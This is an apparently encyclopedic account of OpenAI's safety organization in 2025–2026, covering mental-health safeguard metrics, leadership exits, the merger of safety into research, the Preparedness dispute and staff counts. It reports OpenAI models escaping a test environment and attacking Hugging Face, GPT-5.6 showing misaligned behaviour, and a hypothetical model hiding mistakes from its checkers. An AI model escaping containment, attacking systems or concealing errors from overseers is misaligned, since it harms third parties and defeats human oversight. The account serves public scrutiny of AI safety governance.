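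More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote model answers, analysed replies, rated them for safety and advised on the approach. The result was more flexible than the simplified self-harm policy of 2024, which had counted any hotline number as a flaw. In one of OpenAI's new examples, ChatGPT gives the American crisis line's number with the condition "if you're in the U.S."

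OpenAI gave these estimates for each problem:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in bad replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Drop in bad replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
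| Score on automated tests, August and October versions | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

A "bad" reply here is one that did not fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies, or that clinicians judged undesirable.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even these small percentages imply that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gizmodo added the three groups together and got roughly three million. That is the highest total OpenAI's estimates allow, since some people belong to more than one group. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

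Rare conditions are hard to count. As an invented example, suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 17 people instead of 7. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It did not publish its detectors' error rates.

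The improvement was probably smaller in ordinary use than in the automated tests. Language models did the grading, and OpenAI had built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The old model was therefore almost certain to score poorly. The gains were much smaller on the two existing self-harm tests, where scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for expressions of intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions.

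The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence, because people with relevant training judged about 1,800 replies. Their estimate of the improvement was lower than OpenAI's, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the measured difference between models depends partly on which clinicians did the rating. They were also not fully independent, since the same pool of experts helped define good replies.

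OpenAI had admitted weaknesses in long conversations, and it also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult ones. It promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. This was a lasting result for Model Policy, because OpenAI had released earlier models without such tests.

### Vallone leaves

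In November 2025 Wired reported that Vallone would leave OpenAI at the end of the year. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, temporarily took over Model Policy. In January 2026 Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Jan Leike, the former leader of Superalignment.

Vallone did not give a public reason. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times story, cites two people familiar with her exit who said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The story described her as one of several senior staff who left because OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied the shift and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and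 investment.

Whatever Vallone's reasons for leaving, her job involved a conflict, because a reply that sends a lonely user back to their friends can also make them use ChatGPT less. Gizmodo, drawing on the New York Times, reported that in October the head of ChatGPT had told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was measuring emotional reliance while trying to increase use. Those goals are compatible for most users, but not for the users Vallone was most concerned about.

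Gizmodo also wrote that the mental health team was "bleeding talent", but the only other departure it mentioned was that of Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had left in spring 2024. The article is therefore evidence that the team lost its leader, but not that it shrank.

### The search for a Head of Preparedness

On 27 December 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI was looking for a Head of Preparedness. OpenAI advertised the job as a Safety Systems role, with the new head as the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models and safeguards. The head would also interpret test results, make sure they affected launch decisions and revise the framework when new risks appeared.

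These duties largely reverse the spring arrangement, in which OpenAI divided the technical work among several teams and put Agarwal in charge of safeguard decisions. OpenAI now wanted one person to coordinate the whole process, from the first description of a threat to the finished safeguards. The advisory group kept its place in the framework, so the new head would supply much of the evidence it reviewed.

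The head of Preparedness would lead "a small, high-impact team" and work with the rest of Safety Systems and other parts of the company. OpenAI did not give the team's size. The description suggests that the team focused on core research while larger groups built most of the safeguards, as in 2023. A count of Preparedness's formal members would therefore miss many people who worked on catastrophic risk.

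*OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) gave the pay as $555,000 a year plus equity, a figure its headline rounds down. The salary shows that OpenAI considered the post senior, but it does not indicate the size of the team's budget. Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job". Rogelberg listed mental health among the harms the new head would work to reduce, but the advertisement does not mention it, and the framework's definition of severe harm would normally exclude it.

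OpenAI did not state who had run Preparedness since March. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that Preparedness had lacked a dedicated permanent head since Candela left, and that he had moved to lead recruiting, which he could have done after his healthcare internship. Rogelberg named Aleksander Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela.

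Most likely, nobody held the post for about nine months, and Heidecke and Agarwal covered its duties between them. Heidecke's work included the preparedness evaluations, and Agarwal's group decided what they meant for a launch. Alternatively, OpenAI may have had an unannounced interim head. The work continued in either case, since OpenAI warned in December that its upcoming models might reach High in cybersecurity. That warning may also be why it wanted a full-time head again. It later hired Dylan Scandinaro for the post.

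## 2026: Safety Systems is placed under the research leadership

At the start of 2026, Johannes Heidecke was running Safety Systems and, temporarily, Model Policy. OpenAI was also looking for a Head of Preparedness, and it filled the post within weeks. By the end of July, both Heidecke and the new Head of Preparedness had stepped down, and Safety Systems reported to a vice president of research.

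### Mission Alignment ends in February

In February, OpenAI made its first safety-related change of the year by disbanding Mission Alignment, a team outside Safety Systems. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Mission Alignment's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, and a month later it took over some projects from AGI Readiness.

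Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, although The Next Web and Gizmodo both called it Superalignment's successor. Superalignment was a technical research team of about 20 people. Mission Alignment was about a third of that size and worked on the purpose of the whole company, so it was more similar to AGI Readiness.

The closure probably made little difference to the amount of safety work at OpenAI, since the team had only seven people and Lilian Weng had counted more than 80 in Safety Systems in 2024. But it removed another group whose job was to ask whether the company was doing the right thing overall. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then left in July, after nine years of safety research at the company.

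### Dylan Scandinaro takes over Preparedness

Also in February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness from Anthropic, where he had worked on AGI safety. He wrote on X that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was "not much time" for the work ahead, according to techyes' *Openai poached its new safety executive from anthropic*, a copy of an item in The Verge.

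The post had apparently been vacant for almost a year. Scandinaro took on the broad version of the role that OpenAI had advertised in December and held it for about five months.

### The July merger

In July, Wired's Maxwell Zeff reported that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. OpenAI had just reorganized its safety and research teams, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had explained the new structure in a memo. Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

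Chen said the main reason was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to Wired, he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same week and said it showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Chen did not cite this as a reason in the passages Zeff quoted, but it fits his argument. If training has made a model more willing to act against its developers' intentions, a team that first sees the model shortly before launch can do little except block it or add monitoring, whereas a team involved from the start can ask for different training.

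The merger was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. When OpenAI promoted Chen to chief research officer in March 2025, it made him responsible for pushing the frontier "in capability and safety", according to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). If Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, already reported to Chen, the merger only put a manager between them. The Next Web counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. It did not say when the first was, but it probably meant the changes of autumn 2024, when Weng held the title that Glaese has now.

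Glaese also came from safety research. As head of alignment, she already led the kind of work that OpenAI had kept outside Safety Systems when it closed Superalignment. The merger therefore put research on controlling future models and work on protecting current users under one executive.

Critics focused on Glaese reporting to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, argued that this mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left. A head of Safety Systems who wanted to delay a model would now have to persuade two research executives before reaching the CEO.

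Zeff did not report Heidecke's reasons for leaving. Gizmodo compared safety leadership at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, a fictional band whose drummers keep dying. It offered the generous explanation that the industry is young and the points at which a model needs safety checks may keep moving. It found no direct evidence for the alternative, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

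Many executives with no connection to safety left in the same months. Business Insider counted twelve departures in 2026 by August, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One anonymous source told Axios that the exits were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, an explanation that favors those who remained. Heidecke's departure is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treated safety in particular. The new reporting line is better evidence because OpenAI chose it.

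### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. In its account of the Financial Times story, The Next Web added that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

The news caused alarm mainly because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and the company had taken months to notice. Preparedness existed to anticipate events like this. Jan Leike, the former leader of Superalignment, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", repeating a phrase from his 2024 resignation. Another source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not paying enough attention, according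 to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

The reasons OpenAI gave, as reported in the press, did not entirely match. The company described the change as "streamlining" before its planned public offering, and Altman had been telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards, and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. Streamlining usually means doing the same work with fewer people or managers, but Brockman was promising more and better work. OpenAI could have wanted both, but it gave no staff numbers to show which it got.

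On 18 August OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team. Its spokesperson said the team still existed and had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. Engadget apologized for the earlier version of its article. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its own article, admitted that it should have asked for comment first and left the rest unchanged. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

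The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Financial Times, as other outlets relayed it | OpenAI and Engadget's update |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work continue? | Yes | Yes |
| Do different people lead different risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Scandinaro still run Preparedness? | No | No |
| Where do the leaders work? | Inside existing teams | Under Jain, the head of safety |
| Was the division by subject new? | Yes, from the end of July | Apparently not, if the loss of the head was the only change |
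| Is there still a Preparedness team? | No | Yes |

Only the last three rows are in dispute, and the fourth may not be a real conflict, because the "existing teams" could all belong to Jain's organization. The Next Web criticized the change, warning that decisions about dangerous models would now rest with people inside the teams that ship products. If the three leaders report to the head of safety, as OpenAI said, that warning was wrong or at least exaggerated.

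Another of The Next Web's criticisms, that no single team now had the whole picture, still holds despite OpenAI's denial. By OpenAI's account, Jain has the whole picture, but she is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems, from teen safety to the software for reviewing failures. In December 2025 OpenAI had wanted one senior person to work full-time on catastrophic risk. By August 2026 it had nobody in that position, whether or not a Preparedness team still existed.

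Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. This is close to one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed, so he may be one of the three leaders, but OpenAI did not name them. The change narrowed his job and may also reflect OpenAI's worry about self-improvement, which the company had listed among its main risks in 2025. Weng returned at about the same time to work on it.

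### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October David Robinson, who had led transparency work in Safety Systems, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, almost the whole history of Safety Systems, and had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These reports, called system cards, combine results from many teams, so he would have had an unusually good view of what was and wasn't finished before a launch.

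Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, he argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that they do more damage as models become more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

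He proposed that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow, careful planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to work like this, "but other people do."

The criticism applies to how Safety Systems had worked since 2023. Its staff wrote a rule, trained a model on it, watched what happened after release and corrected the rule. That method works for a model that refuses to discuss baseball, because each mistake does little harm and shows the staff what to fix. It works much less well for a model that can break into other companies' computers, because the first mistake may do serious harm. The comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness, because engineers understand reactor failures well enough to design a backup for each kind, while AI developers are still surprised by what their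 models do. Slow planning would give developers more time to find these surprises without helping them know where to look.

A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures respond to the Hugging Face attack but not to Robinson's complaint about pace. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, which Robinson doubted.

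OpenAI's decision to shelve the launch of Astra, its strongest model, was better evidence in its favour than the statement. It shelved the launch in the week of the essay because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which shows that it was not ignoring its testers. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Robinson could reply that a planned launch should not have got that far with a model that was going to fail.

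In the press accounts of the essay, Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture and speed and did not mention the July merger. He had worked under Weng and Heidecke as well as Jain, so his complaint may cover years when Safety Systems was more separate from research. If so, undoing the merger alone would not satisfy him.

*OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, is a less reliable account of his departure. The headline is wrong, because Jain was the head of safety. The article cites unnamed media reports that Robinson left during "ongoing reshuffling" in the safety team. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with outsiders. OpenAI made a similar accusation when it fired two members of Superalignment in April 2024. If the new report is right, Safety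 Systems or its neighbouring teams lost at least four people within about two weeks.

### Who was in charge by December

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent head of Safety Systems by early December 2026. Its spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in August, without the word "interim", but that may have been shorthand. The main posts had changed as follows in a year:

| Post | December 2025 | December 2026 |
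|---|---|---|
| Executive above Safety Systems | Chen, whose remit included safety | Glaese, who reports to Chen |
| Head of Safety Systems | Heidecke | Jain, named as interim head in July |
| Head of Preparedness | Vacant and advertised | No known head since Scandinaro; three leaders by subject |
| Head of Model Policy | Vallone, about to leave, with Heidecke as temporary replacement | Not public |
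| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal, unless her one-year term had ended | Not public; Agarwal left in July |
| Head of Mission Alignment | Achiam | Team closed |

In spring 2025, OpenAI divided preparedness work among several teams. It went back to a single Head of Preparedness in February 2026, then divided the work again that summer. OpenAI kept its written framework through these changes and still used the framework's High and Critical levels to judge Astra, even though most of the people who had run the process in 2025 had moved on.

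### Integration or independence

The case for integration is strongest for problems that begin before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a safety organization that concentrated on deployment would have acted too late. Methods such as deliberative alignment also have to be part of a model's main training, which researchers control. As with the Preparedness move of 2024, a shared manager can settle disputes quickly. If testers found three weeks before a planned launch that a new model hid its mistakes from the people checking it, that manager could order new training the same day.

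The case for an independent safety team concerns launches that new training would delay. Glaese and her superior, Chen, are both responsible for research progress as well as safety. Either could honestly decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, and testers who disagreed would have to appeal above their own managers. The Next Web reported critics' view that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Chen's reason for the merger, shorter release cycles, makes this concern more serious because testers will need to ask for more time more often.

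Advocates of integration want safety staff to influence a model during development, while those who favor independence want someone able to reject the finished model. A company can do both by keeping daily safety work inside research and giving the final assessment to people who report to someone outside it. Before July, OpenAI had something like this on paper, with a Head of Preparedness whose main duty was assessment. Afterwards, separate assessment depended mostly on the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

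The advisory group can only make recommendations, and OpenAI has not said who leads it now. The committee has real power, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had delayed releases. It became better able to question the test results staff send it when Paul Christiano joined in September. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government.

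Events in the autumn went better than the critics had feared. In August The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or leave somebody else to discover it. In September OpenAI published its own finding that Astra had reached the Critical level, then shelved the launch. Both happened after the merger, so a safety organization inside research could still contribute to stopping a major product, although OpenAI did not say whether the safety staff, the executives or the committee had insisted on it. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to be careful, because regulators and politicians were watching after the Hugging Face attack. The structure has not yet been tested on a disputed result that outsiders know nothing about.

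## How large the organization was relative to OpenAI

OpenAI grew from a few hundred employees in early 2023 to several thousand by 2026, so its safety organization could hire steadily and still become a smaller part of the company. The best public figures suggest that Safety Systems made up about 4% to 5% of OpenAI's staff in late 2024, and that all its safety groups combined made up about 4% in spring 2026. Both estimates are rough because OpenAI does not publish staff numbers for its teams, and outside estimates of its total staff in 2024 differ by a factor of more than two.

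### Five counts of safety staff

Lilian Weng gave the only count limited to Safety Systems, writing when she left in November 2024 that the team had more than 80 people. She had run it from the start, so there is little reason to doubt the number, but it is less clear which teams she included. Human-AI Interaction, later called Model Policy, was already part of Safety Systems, and Preparedness had probably joined by then. If Weng counted both, her count included people who tested models for dangerous knowledge of biology and people who wrote rules for conversations about self-harm. It would not have included the researchers who had moved from Superalignment to OpenAI's research unit.

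In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By AGI safety he meant work on keeping a future, very capable system under control, so his estimate would have included few of Weng's 80.

A drop of 14 is plausible. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo, William Saunders and the two researchers OpenAI fired in April bring the total to 14, although Kokotajlo may not have counted the same people. He had been gone for four months, so he probably relied partly on friends who still worked there. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record and considered debate about the risks "crucial", but did not correct the numbers.

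Kokotajlo's figures follow one group of people, so they do not show how many people OpenAI hired for other safety work. About a week later, The New York Times' *OpenAI, Still Haunted by Its Chaotic Past, Is Trying to Grow Up* (2024) reported that the company had hired AI safety researchers and disinformation experts over the previous several months. So OpenAI could have been losing specialists in future systems while hiring people to make ChatGPT safer.

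*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey of organizations around the world, gives the lowest count. It estimated that OpenAI had 15 full-time equivalents in technical safety, compared with 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and listed another 10 at OpenAI under governance. The author made "an intuitive guess" after looking at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

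The author explained that the low numbers for the big companies covered teams working full time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Engineers who build monitoring for ChatGPT and people who write rules for it would probably not count. The author acknowledged that the method could miss many employees who work on safety part of the time. One reader suspected that the real field was one and a half to two times as large as the survey's total, because the author had revised the figures for earlier years upwards. The figure of 15 is therefore a low estimate for a narrow group. It also can't be used to measure growth at OpenAI, because the author assumed that each organization had the same number of staff in every year since its founding.

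In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called spending on safety jobs "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

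Olson called this "a rough estimate". Mentat pointed out that she had not disclosed how she counted or which jobs she considered safety jobs. Including or excluding alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, or policy could change the total a lot. Mentat also put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, without attributing either figure to Olson. If her total did include 200 people at OpenAI, the company's share was about 4.4%, and the other three averaged about 2.7%.

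The comparison to a single flight became less accurate when others reused it. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) applied it to everyone in the AI industry whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm. But the 2025 survey had estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field, roughly three times Olson's total for four companies.

Zico Kolter gave the largest count of OpenAI's safety staff, about 200, when he testified in May 2026. The figure comes from the headline of a short live update in The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The update's text gives his list of safety groups but not the question he was answering, so it is unclear whether he had an exact definition of safety work in mind.

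Kolter's count is the broadest of the five because it covers alignment and investigations as well as Safety Systems. It may still leave out much of the enforcement work, since OpenAI's job listings have separate labels for "Intelligence & Investigations" and "Trust & Safety". Kolter has followed OpenAI since he attended its launch party in 2015, according to his interview in Fortune, but he is a director, not a manager. He was under oath, but he presumably got the number from staff.

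### OpenAI's headcount

Sam Altman gave OpenAI's headcount as 375 in January 2023, according to Observer (2024), and The Information reported the same number for February. By late 2023 The Information put it at 770. OpenAI therefore doubled in size in the year it formed Safety Systems, so Weng's team could have doubled too without becoming a larger part of the company.

The 2024 figures for OpenAI's headcount are much less reliable. CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*, a trade press article, gives more than 1,500 for late in the year without citing a source. Observer found over 2,000 on LinkedIn in the middle of the year, but LinkedIn counts everyone who names OpenAI as their employer, which can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated their profiles. SQ Magazine gives 3,531 for September.

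The last figure is almost certainly too high. SQ Magazine itself reports that OpenAI hired up to 50 people a week at its peak in late 2023 and early 2024. Even if the company had kept up that pace from November 2023 until September 2024 and nobody had left, it would have reached only about 2,900 people. SQ Magazine also reports that OpenAI gave retention bonuses to nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, shortly before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. That implies a staff of about 3,000, so if the last figure were right, the company would have shrunk during a hiring boom.

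Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) gives a headcount of 2,659 for July 2025, which fits reasonably well with about 3,000 a month later. But Unify, which sells software to sales teams, is careless with details. Its page lists 5,012 employees in New York, more than its total for the whole company, and gives the year's growth as 7.2% in one place and more than a third in another. The larger rate implies roughly 2,000 employees in mid-2024, close to LinkedIn's count. A range of 1,500 to 2,000 for late 2024 is therefore more plausible than 3,531, though none of the sources for that range is strong.

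In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) attributes the report to two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify it, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Two informed sources are still better evidence than an automated estimate, and 4,500 is consistent with a headcount of about 3,000 the previous summer.

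Automated headcount estimates can be far off. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, more than twice the Financial Times figure from three months earlier. Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data, classes the organization as a financial services company and divides its staff into finance and operations, sales and marketing, and engineering, with no category for research. The 256% growth it reports since 2023 also implies about 2,800 employees in that year, when OpenAI had at most 770.

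The planned hires were mainly for product development, engineering, research and sales. Intelligibberish treated the absence of safety from that list as a sign of OpenAI's priorities, but the categories are too broad to show this. OpenAI could count safety researchers under research and the people who build its monitoring under engineering.

### The percentages

Each share in the table below is the number of safety staff divided by OpenAI's total staff at about the same time. Weng's count of 80, for example, is 5.3% of 1,500 staff but 2.3% of 3,531. The 3,531 figure for 2024 is doubtful, but the table includes it to show how much the share depends on the total used.

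| Count | Date | Safety staff | OpenAI's total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AGI safety, before the departures | Early 2024 | About 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| Kokotajlo: AGI safety, after the departures | August 2024 | About 16 | 1,500–3,531 | 0.5–1.1% |
| Weng: Safety Systems | November 2024 | More than 80 | 1,500–3,531 | 2.3–5.3% |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*: technical safety research | 2025 | 15 | 2,659–3,000 | 0.5–0.6% |
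| Kolter: all safety groups | May 2026 | About 200 | 4,500–5,200 | 3.8–4.4% |
| Olson: four companies together | March 2026 | About 373 | More than 11,000 | 3.4% |

The upper figure of 5,200 for May 2026 assumes that OpenAI had hired steadily towards its target since March. Kolter's 200 would be 2% of the company based on Revelio Labs' total.

If OpenAI had 1,500 to 2,000 employees in late 2024, the more plausible range, Safety Systems made up 4% to 5.3% of the company. The survey left out most of the jobs that Weng had counted, so its much lower share for 2025 does not mean that safety staff disappeared.

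In Kokotajlo's row, AGI safety staff fell by nearly half while the rest of the company at least doubled, so their share fell by more than two-thirds. This is the clearest decline in any of the public numbers, but it also relies most heavily on one person's memory.

With 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep them at 4.4% of its workforce, roughly 155 more than Kolter counted in May. If it hired no more safety staff, their share would fall to 2.5%.

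Total staff may not be the right comparison for judging whether these shares are too small. If OpenAI hired 1,000 salespeople, the safety share would drop, although the models would be no more dangerous and the same people would be testing them. For catastrophic risks, a better comparison would be with the number of researchers making models more capable, but OpenAI does not publish that number either.

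The number of users is more relevant to the harms that ordinary users encounter. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, or about 4 million for each of the 200 people Kolter counted the following spring, a count that includes people who never work on ChatGPT. A rule trained into a model applies to every conversation, so the staff do not have to grow as fast as the audience. But more users means more unusual cases, such as the long conversations in which OpenAI's safeguards weakened in 2025, and people have to notice those cases and decide what to do about them.

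### Why 80 and 200 do not form a growth curve

Weng's count of 80 people covered only Safety Systems, while Kolter's 200 covered several groups, including Safety Systems. The two figures therefore don't show that the organization grew two and a half times in 18 months.

OpenAI has not published how many people worked in Kolter's other groups in November 2024, so growth cannot be measured. If, hypothetically, 20 people worked on alignment and investigations outside Safety Systems at the time, the comparable total would have been 100, and safety staff would have doubled by May 2026. If there were 80, the total would have been 160, and growth would have been only 25%.

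Reorganizations can also change a team's size without any hiring. Someone who studied the control of superintelligence in early 2024 could be missing from Weng's count but included in Kolter's without having changed research subject. Kolter also testified before the merger of July 2026, which put alignment and Safety Systems under one vice president. A future count of that vice president's staff could be much higher than 80 even if neither group had grown.

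Safety staff in Kolter's broad sense probably became a smaller part of OpenAI between late 2024 and spring 2026, even though their number rose. OpenAI's total staff grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5 over those 18 months, if it had 1,500 to 2,000 employees at the start. Safety staff would have grown by a factor of 2.5 if nobody outside Safety Systems had worked on safety in November 2024, but some people did, including the researchers who continued Superalignment's work, so the actual growth was smaller.

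This conclusion depends on rejecting the figure of 3,531. If OpenAI was already that large in September 2024, it grew by less than half, and the safety share could have risen. Weng's "more than 80" could slightly strengthen the conclusion, because Safety Systems would have grown less if the true figure was 89.

### What job openings add

Job openings are the only staffing data that OpenAI keeps publicly up to date, and they show where the company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the openings at leading AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. In early March 2026, go-to-market jobs (sales and related work such as helping customers adopt the product) made up 28% of OpenAI's openings, up from 18% a year earlier. Research made up 7%.

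Anthropic was also shifting towards sales, from 17% to 31%, with research at 12%. OpenAI's research share was lower.

Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety jobs separately. They counted 21 openings in chip development, which they put at 3% of OpenAI's total. That implies about 700 openings, of which roughly 200 were in go-to-market and 50 in research. Most of the jobs that OpenAI advertises under Safety Systems are for researchers, so they would probably be among those 50, along with openings for work on making models more capable.

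OpenAI could advertise many more safety jobs than before even if their share of all openings fell, because sales openings could grow faster. Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* counted 451 openings at OpenAI, about three times as many as a year earlier. The article is undated but probably from 2025, since the later totals are all higher. If openings tripled while the go-to-market share rose from 18% to 28%, all other openings would still have grown to about 2.6 times their earlier number.

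Thinknum, which sells this kind of data to investors, focused more on pay. Advertised salaries averaged $398,077 in Safety Systems and $407,500 in Security, both below the $507,500 for a team working on new products. Thinknum concluded that OpenAI no longer saw safety as a compliance cost but as a source of value.

Pay is weak evidence of the organization's size. High salaries could mean only that experienced machine learning researchers are expensive, whatever they work on. One high salary can also distort the average for a small group of jobs. Ten jobs at $380,000 and one at $555,000, the salary OpenAI offered for its Head of Preparedness, would average about $396,000. Thinknum named Safety Systems among the largest hiring clusters but did not give the number of openings, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was paying a few people very well or building a large team.

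OpenAI's careers page is more useful because it lists the team for each job. On 2 December 2026 it had 866 openings. The table gives the minimum number of openings for the team labels most relevant to safety, and for one commercial label as a comparison.

| Label | Openings (at least) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | 13 | Agent safety, cyber safety training, monitoring for misalignment |
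| Trust & Safety | 12 | Fraud analysis, safety of consumer devices, response to critical harm |
| Alignment | 4 | Interpretability, monitoring of models' written reasoning |
| Model Policy | 3 | Agents, national security, new kinds of misuse |
| Forward Deployed Engineering | 43 | Engineers placed with customers in banking, healthcare and law |

Safety Systems thus accounted for at least 1.5% of OpenAI's openings. With Alignment and Model Policy, the share was at least 2.3%, and with Trust & Safety, at least 3.7%. OpenAI advertised more than three times as many jobs for engineers who work with customers as for Safety Systems.

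Department labels on job openings understate how much safety work OpenAI was hiring for. It listed a data scientist for Preparedness under Data Science, a program manager for Safety Systems under Research Programs & Operations, and engineers who build child safety tools under Applied AI. Two product manager openings, one for the safety of agents and one for frontier risks, were also outside the safety teams. The work of making ChatGPT safe evidently extends into departments that a count of Safety Systems would leave out.

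80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, instead selects jobs by their content. In March 2026 it listed 30 OpenAI openings in safety, policy and security, about 4% of the company's roughly 700 openings at the time. That number depends on the nonprofit's judgment as well as OpenAI's hiring. The nonprofit has concerns about OpenAI's safety record and recommends almost no other jobs there.

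The careers page lists only vacancies, so it shows nothing directly about existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson noted that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A team with few openings might be small or full. The 13 openings in Safety Systems would mean expansion if nobody had left that autumn, but they might only fill the places of people who had left.

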